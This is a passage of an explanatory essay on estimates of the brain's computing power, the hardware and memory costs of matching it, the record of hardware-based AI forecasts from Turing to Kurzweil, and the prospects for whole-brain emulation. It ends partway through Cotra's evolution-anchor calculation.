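People often quote only Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵, but he judged it just "more likely than not" to be enough, so the probability that it falls short could be nearly one half. His higher threshold, 10²¹, is a million times larger, or about 20 doublings of computing power. A forecast that treats 10¹⁵ as a measured property of the brain ignores this uncertainty.

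Some writers think the requirement is much higher. Carlsmith's survey includes a 2015 estimate of about 10²¹ FLOP/s by Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, who counted possible computations in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. If each branch processes its inputs before passing them on, a model that only adds up spikes leaves out a lot of computation.

Carlsmith replies that the branching limits the added computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply such a function before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Even giving every input its own branch would raise the total only about elevenfold. This reply works best for a model that updates every input at every step. If the model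 processes inputs only when spikes arrive but has to update the branches continually, the branches could multiply the computation by 100 or more.

Beniaguev, Segev and London's work on a network that imitates a single neuron gives more direct support for a high figure. Carlsmith calculated that the network in the 2020 version needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He gave this estimate limited weight, partly because a smaller network might have done as well.

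Spieler and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 53,000 parameters, that did as well. If each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a neuron needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s and the brain about 10¹⁹. Their variant with 8,000 parameters would bring the estimate for the brain below 2 × 10¹⁸. These are rough conversions for a rat neuron, and human neurons may need more. Still, better methods of imitating neurons have lowered one of the main estimates supporting 10²¹ by at least two orders of magnitude. The lower estimates are still ten or more times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range.

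Even an accurate estimate of the computing power needed to imitate a neuron wouldn't show how much useful computation the neuron does. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though nobody could use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's calculations.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a different question in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. The cost of an emulation depends on how much biological detail it includes. Carlsmith quotes these figures from the roadmap:

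| What the emulation models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behavior of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, or from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. The participants weren't a representative sample of neuroscientists. Their answers don't contradict Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, because a machine could do everything a person does without copying the brain's metabolism. The high figures matter most to forecasts in which the software comes from copying a brain.

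### Figures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly reuse the older estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which asks how many minds computers could support, takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from Carlsmith. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also starts from his figure but raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. The result is 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of 100. The adjustment is reasonable as a precaution, but no new measurement supports its size.

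*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It adopts the figure as a convenient unit and says that a computer of that speed would not necessarily reproduce a mind. Numbers can also change as people copy them. The paper cites a 2015 study for "4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", whereas Carlsmith quotes the same study as finding at least 4.7 *bits*, which is about 26 states.

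*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for the human brain, between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. (Another passage gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸.) The estimate comes from a new model, but its most important input is a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the brief pause it needs after each spike. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by those rates reproduces the published range, which is therefore something like a theoretical maximum that a living brain couldn't sustain. With an average of one spike per second, the same multiplication gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

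*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2008 roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s and says that requirements remain "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues also counted the operations in two fairly simple kinds of brain model. They estimate that running either kind at human scale would take a large cluster of chips, but no larger than those AI companies already have. Neither model includes lasting changes to synapses, so such an emulation couldn't form new memories.

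Several recent papers give figures near 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶, but most of these figures trace back to Carlsmith or to the same way of counting synapses, so they are not independent confirmations. The work on imitating single neurons is newer evidence, but these papers don't use it to revise their figures.

### Memory and bandwidth

In his estimates, Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. This is a demanding assumption for a model that represents every synapse.

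Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one chip would be fast enough by Carlsmith's central figure. But it has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 100,000 to a million gigabytes, which would fill 1,250 to 12,500 of these chips. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths for a large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

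Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves, is a separate limit. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so it must do about 300 operations per byte to reach full speed. In the simplest brain model, the computer fetches one synapse's strength and does one addition each time a spike arrives there. The chip would then run at about 0.3% of its top speed because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. AI companies reduce this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that each number fetched from memory is used in many calculations, but a simulation of one brain can't do this.

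Dividing the synapses among thousands of chips adds another difficulty, because spikes then have to travel between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the connections between chips, not processing speed, the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains. Over the past few decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4 over the same interval. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, has about 540 times as much memory and is about 42,400 times as fast. A forecast that extrapolates only FLOP/s will therefore be too early for any machine that works by simulating synapses.

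Programmers can reduce the traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith's method assumes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could also cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude. But the software for this is immature, and the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once. These problems apply to machines that simulate the brain's synapses. A human-level machine that stored its knowledge more compactly than the brain might need much less memory.

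### The price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so reaching his central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have taken ten of them, at $100,000. A single H100 can match that figure. It sold for roughly $30,000 when new, and later chips perform more operations per dollar. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore $10,000 to $30,000 for the processor, excluding the rest of the machine. A $30,000 chip used continuously for four years costs about 86 cents an hour. Electricity adds seven cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, since the chip draws about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain.

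The price rises steeply if Carlsmith's central figure is too low or if memory is the constraint. A machine needing 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take 100 such chips, costing up to $3 million. Holding one byte per synapse in fast memory would take up to 12,500 chips, costing up to $375 million. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was unlikely to be necessary, a single system running in real time would need a million chips, costing up to $30 billion and drawing about 700 megawatts. All these costs cover only the compute for running a system.

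## Forecasts from hardware alone and how they turned out

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used the trend in the price of computing power to predict when AI will reach human level. The classic method is to plot how much computing power a given sum of money buys each year, extend the line into the future, and find the year when it reaches the computing power of the brain.

If computing power doubles at a steady rate, a formula does the same job:

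years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's computing power ÷ today's computing power)

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. His lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was 67 times higher, or about six doublings away (log₂ 67 ≈ 6). Six doublings take six years if computing power doubles every 12 months and nine years if it doubles every 18 months, so he expected a fast enough supercomputer between 2004 and 2008. His upper estimate, 10¹⁷, gave dates between 2015 and 2024.

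If an estimate of the brain's computing power is 1,000 times too low, the forecast date is too early by only 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, and by about 7.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. This is why such forecasts usually come out at "decades" whichever estimate the forecaster prefers. Only extreme estimates change this. With 18-month doubling, the highest published estimate, 10⁴³ FLOP/s, would take about 155 years longer to reach than the lowest, 10¹².

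The date in a hardware forecast can depend more on the choice of machine than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. For a $1,000 home computer to match the speed of a $20 million supercomputer, the price of that speed must fall 20,000-fold, which takes over 21 years at the same doubling time. Checking a hardware forecast therefore requires knowing which kind of computer it refers to.

### Turing and Good

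Turing (1950) made one of the two best-known early forecasts. He based it on an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

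Turing thought computers were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce 10⁹ digits in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He hoped it would be quicker to write a program resembling a child's mind and then teach it.

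By 2000, an ordinary home computer had the 10⁹ bits of memory Turing had specified, but no program could play the imitation game as well as he had predicted. Language models reached that standard in the mid-2020s, about 25 years late, and used thousands of times more memory.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set a much harder target. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered it "more probable than not" that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity would be built in the twentieth century. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than neurons do, but because the brain does vastly more at once, he concluded that the machine would probably have to be massively parallel. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred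 billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would provide even a much smaller sum before seeing such a machine work.

Good gave no calculation to support the year 2000, and his forecast failed. His guesses about the design were much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would be highly skilled with language and would learn partly by reinforcement.

### Moravec's successive dates

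Moravec, who estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, used the graph for more than twenty years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his expectations changed. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still suggested that machines might equal people by the next decade. But nobody funded an Apollo project for AI, and by the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years.

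For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the estimate to 10¹³ and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he raised it again, to 10¹⁴, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2030. The new forecast required ten times the speed at a tenth of the price. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, that should have delayed the date by about ten years, but the date hardly moved because newer data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

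Critics sometimes cite an earlier date. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. In the real book, Moravec expected a supercomputer to have enough power by roughly that year, but he didn't expect anyone to use one to imitate a person. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explains that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do this when millions of real people were available cheaply. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

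Moravec predicted in that 1998 article that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030, and this has come true. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing between $1,000 and $2,000 could do 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations per second. The match is loose, since Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer and a graphics card reaches its top speed only on highly repetitive work. His forecast of what the machines would do extends to the late 2040s. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century.

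### Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years. Someone had complained that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

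Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but he acknowledged the uncertainty. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants had thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand, while another suspected that single neurons did so much computing that the gap might be ten orders of magnitude. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware might stop improving before it matched the brain. He also expected programmers to make many false starts, so human-level machines would probably arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

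Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1996 when he gave his date of 2021. In a passage that Papworth copied into a blog post, he calculated the year from the speed of computers at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. He also expected progress to accelerate once machines did the research. If their speed doubled after two years, the next doubling would take one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He abandoned the date long before it passed. Chalmers noted in 2010 that Yudkowsky's page was marked "obsolete" and that he no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky called forecasts based on biology "the trick that never works".

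Bostrom's 1998 article outlines "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the century, but it does not predict it. He added in 2008 that one could also outline a case against, and he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. He had made a separate estimate for the software, a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to implement them by about 2012, which they did not.

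The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to make the graph famous. In his mid-1990s essay *Turing's Prophecy*, he wrote that every calculator and computer since 1890 falls on an essentially straight line if the vertical scale is logarithmic, meaning that equal distances stand for equal multiples and steady exponential growth looks straight. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* is the usual source for his prediction of human-level AI by about 2029. According to Dettmers, Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain by about 2020 and allowed another decade for software.

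Kurzweil's hardware date was for a $1,000 computer, and it was too optimistic by his own 1999 estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2020, a graphics card at about that price performed roughly 10¹⁴, a 200th of his estimate. His date for human-level AI is still three years away.

Dettmers objected that Kurzweil relied on outdated neuroscience, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. But his own estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, doesn't support that conclusion by itself. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 ran at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Reaching his estimate from there would take about 15 doublings, which at 18 months each would last until about 2038. Reaching it only after 2100 would require a doubling time of nearly six years. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his other claim, that Kurzweil was also wrong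 about the growth of computing.

### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second by 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. Bostrom noted this in a postscript to his article and added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

In May 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It cost over $100 million, and the American government wanted it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion and cars had driven themselves around a mock town, but no program could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. Supercomputers passed Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ by 2018, well within the range of dates he had given.

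A single machine that a small company could afford reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2017, when Nvidia put eight V100 chips in a box for roughly $150,000. Image classifiers already rivalled people at sorting the ImageNet photographs, and AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of Go, yet programs that generated text usually lost the thread within a paragraph. In 2022 a single H100 chip reached the same speed for about a fifth of the price. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could hold a conversation, write simple programs and explain a joke, though it also made things up. (Roadrunner's figure is for 64-bit numbers and the Nvidia figures are for 16-bit numbers, which take much less circuitry to multiply, so the fall in price is partly a fall in precision.)

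The forecasts about hardware have done much better than the forecasts about intelligence.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machines do well at the imitation game by about 2000 | Failed; came true about 25 years late |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence perhaps in the 1980s | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Came true early |
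| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Failed; he had withdrawn it |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second in home computers before 2030 | Came true, roughly |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ between 2004 and 2024 | Came true |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 | Open; he gave it under 50% |
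| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by about 2029 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast now looks the closest of the open forecasts to coming true, because human-level AI is easier to reach than the superhuman machines that Vinge and Bostrom predicted. AI's recent results in mathematics make a date around 2030 seem much less far-fetched than it did in 2005.

### Whether software follows cheap hardware

Chalmers rejected hardware extrapolation because he thought the history of AI showed that software was the bottleneck. Others added that extending a trend is a poor way to predict unless one understands its causes, and that nobody understood what produces intelligence. Computers had outdone people at raw calculation for decades without becoming intelligent, so these critics saw no reason to think more speed would change that.

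In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows research on the brain. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually find more special cases and need more specialized knowledge to make sense of them, so further progress gets harder even as computing power keeps growing. Allen and Greaves thought human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, so they saw no reason to expect it as soon as the hardware was powerful enough.

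Kurzweil replied that they had exaggerated how complicated the brain's design is. The genome contains far too little information to specify each connection separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated structures whose details come from learning. Moravec had made the same point in 1998, when he compared the brain's 100 billion neurons with a genome of only a few billion bits. Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of about 43,000.

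Moravec attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. Research groups had multiplied and funding had shrunk, so researchers used cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best hardware for the publicity. Chess programs went from terrible play in the 1950s to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves they could examine.

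The economist Robin Hanson objected to this evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech recognition precisely because those fields needed so much computing, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Progress in those three fields couldn't show that faster computers would help with the problems these researchers had chosen.

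Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, the field shouldn't fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on hardware for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers each have a $100,000 computer, prices halve every year, and human-level AI arrives in year 20. Keeping only ten researchers and giving them all the money for computers would provide the necessary computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He still called computing power "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but his answer implies that a date forecast from hardware also depends on having enough people to find the software.

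The rise of deep learning after 2012 supports Moravec and Kurzweil more than their critics. Researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, using backpropagation, a method from the 1980s that works out how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom had written in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons. When Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to the right algorithms, backpropagation, one of the most important, had been in textbooks for years, but computers had been too slow for researchers to see what it could do.

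The complexity brake had little effect on this work because the engineers didn't need to understand the brain. Allen and Greaves may still be right about neuroscience, and if so, the brake would slow anyone trying to copy a brain. But they wrongly assumed that human-level software had to come from a scientific theory of the mind.

Chalmers's objection has held up better as a warning about dates. The years after Blue Gene/L showed that fast hardware didn't automatically produce good software. Researchers still had to invent new network designs, including the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is used in ChatGPT. Hanson's doubt about knowledge was also partly justified. Language models acquired their general knowledge from enormous amounts of text, which was available only because people had written it and put it online. Graphs of computing power don't include that text. The classic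 graph also leaves out training compute, which later forecasters had to add.

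## Getting the software by copying the brain or repeating evolution

People could get human-level software without a theory of the mind by copying a working brain or by repeating the kind of search that produced brains. Chalmers based his two arguments on these routes. In his reply to critics, he wrote that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, and that understanding could follow once people could experiment on the emulation. Both routes look possible in principle, but current evidence gives little reason to expect either to supply the software within thirty years.

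### Recording, mapping and running

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating a brain with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain, or report that there wasn't one.

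Emulating a brain requires recording the activity of living neurons, mapping how they connect, and running a model based on both. The map shows which neurons can influence which others. The recordings show how each neuron responds, and researchers can also test the finished model against them.

Recording neural activity is the furthest behind. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond but reach at most a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second and misses many individual spikes. The best coverage so far is about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Nobody has yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect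 this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behavior, and then infer the behavior of neurons in larger brains from their structure, which nobody can do yet.

Mapping is easier because the tissue is dead and researchers can take as long as they like. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have finished whole wiring maps, called connectomes, for *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date in September 2026, covering the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit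 loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, which earlier maps had left out.

Mammals are much further off. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. A human sample of about the same size is less than a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. They also estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

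The main obstacles to running a brain model are memory and moving data between chips, but a computer that overcame both would still need a model to run. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data about the brain a more fundamental limitation than the hardware.

### The price of a human wiring map

Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At the lower price, a map of a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost

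86,000,000,000 × $100 = $8.6 trillion

At the worm's price it would have cost $1.4 quadrillion, more than ten times what the whole world produces in a year.

The $8.6 trillion figure is not a forecast, and it may be too low for present methods because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches than a fish larva's. A 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse, reported in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives some idea of the difference. It put the cost of imaging all 70 million neurons at $200 million to $300 million, and the cost of paying people to correct the tracing at another $7 billion to $21 billion. The total is about $100 to $300 per neuron.

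Nearly all of this money would go on checking, which AI is quickly taking over. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the latest methods bring the cost of checking down to about the cost of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to $400–600 million, or $6 to $9 per neuron. At that price per neuron, a human map would cost roughly $500–750 billion. Cheaper microscopes could reduce this further. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, very roughly estimates that scanning a human brain could cost about $4 billion with a method that swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses. The equipment doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale, and the images would take up more than two billion terabytes.

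Cost could therefore become a much smaller obstacle within a few decades. A complete map of the brain would still not be a working model of it, as forty years of research on one small worm have shown.

### What the worm's wiring left out

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, a team led by John White published a map of their connections, including about 5,000 chemical synapses. The team's computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs. If a wiring map were enough to build an emulation, someone should have emulated the worm soon afterwards, because simulating 302 neurons takes very little computing power.

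Copying a brain is hard partly because the same wiring can support very different behavior. If a map of the worm's 302 neurons left open only whether each one excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to, there would be 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible models. Biologists can eliminate most of them by finding out which chemicals each neuron releases, but they also need to know how strong each connection is and how each cell responds. Many of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, and their voltage rises and falls smoothly. Researchers have measured only a few of the channels that control this voltage, so modellers have had to borrow values from other animals.

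The worm's neurons also communicate outside the wiring, partly by releasing more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because of chemical signals outside the synapses.

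Current models reproduce a small part of what a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but its simulated neurons controlled the body without receiving feedback from it. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added this feedback. Its simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. But the strengths of its neural connections are fixed, so it can't learn, whereas a real worm learns to approach smells that it associates with food. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but they didn't control a body.

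The worm's history is a weaker argument against copying brains than it may seem, because for most of those forty years nobody could collect the missing data. Researchers couldn't activate the worm's neurons with light until 2005, and good recordings of many neurons at once came even later. The worm may also be an awkward test case, since its neurons rarely spike and its body bends while researchers film the neurons. But the history does show that the wiring alone isn't enough. A scan of a human brain today would lack the same kinds of information for nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

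Brute-force emulation therefore requires more understanding than Chalmers's remark might suggest. Engineers need accurate rules for how each type of cell responds and changes, even if they don't need a theory of thought.

### The fly in a simulated body

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024, researchers published a full map of an adult fly's brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. The model has no detailed cell biology, but it predicted which circuits the fly uses for feeding and grooming. Apparently, at least some behavior can be worked out from the wiring and a good guess about which synapses excite and which inhibit.

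In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly's body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's main claim. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

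A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the program reads only a handful of them. One pair steers, another neuron sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The simulated eyes barely affect the fly's behavior, and the model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. Eon Systems warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The demonstration shows that a simulated brain can choose between a few ready-made actions, but it falls far short of emulating a fly.

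Learning is probably the hardest part to add. To see how synapses change over hours or days, researchers would need to look at the same ones repeatedly, but the methods that produce clear images of synapses destroy the tissue. By the 2026 memo's estimate, an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That wouldn't be enough for human-level AI, since an average person can learn the rules of a new card game and still be playing it an hour later.

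The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes Stanford researchers' plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful. Even a very accurate twin might not be an emulation, because a model can learn to predict measurements of a brain without reproducing the processes that cause them, just as the diary model can learn a writer's style.

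### Centuries or decades

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in their 2008 roadmap that people might be able to emulate a human brain within decades. Chalmers was "a little skeptical" and allowed about three centuries for it. Neuroscientists today are closer to the roadmap's estimate. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation "a matter of when, not if" and estimates that it is probably a few decades away.

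The sizes of completed maps give a rough check on these dates. Researchers had mapped 302 neurons by 1986 and about 140,000, in a fly, by 2024. That is nearly nine doublings in 38 years, or one every 4.3 years. A human brain would take another 19 doublings. At the same pace, the first human map would arrive around 2106, and researchers would still have to turn it into a working model. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, and the recent fall in costs suggests progress could now be much faster. But it would have to be nearly three times as fast to produce the map alone by 2056.

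AI could speed up work on brain emulation enormously, but the 2026 memo predicts that human-level AI will arrive before the first human emulation. It estimates that the emulation would probably take at least another year after that, because people or robots would still have to prepare, slice and scan real tissue. If human-level AI helps to finish the first emulation, then the software for human-level AI must have come from somewhere else.

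### Whether engineers can do what evolution did

Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and Moravec argued in 1976 that animal intelligence should give engineers similar confidence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two ways people argue from evolution. Some infer that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce, so engineers will probably find their own way to do it. Others propose running something like evolution on computers, by creating many programs, keeping the most capable, varying them and repeating.

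The inference about difficulty depends on an assumption about how capable engineers are compared with evolution. Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to experiment on. Foresight gave aircraft designers a large advantage once they understood lift and had light engines, but it helps much less when designers don't know what makes a design work. Shulman and Bostrom note that evidence of engineers' ability must come from something other than evolution. They add that someone confident enough in AI researchers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since such researchers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

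Engineers would have some advantages if they ran evolution on computers. They wouldn't have to evolve a metabolism, because computers run on electricity. They could select directly for intelligence, whereas natural selection often favors a brain that uses less energy or better resistance to parasites. They could also skip kinds of mutation that are always fatal. Whether these shortcuts would reduce the computation enough to make the approach practical depends on how much computation evolution used.

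### How much computation evolution used

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it might take to train a "transformative" model, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from human-level AI. Her report uses several biological anchors, and the evolution anchor is the total computation of all nervous systems in the history of animals. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

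1. Animals have had neurons for about a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. The average ancestor was tiny. Cotra assumes that its brain did about as much computing as a nematode worm's, or 10⁴ FLOP/s.
3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
4. The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵, or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

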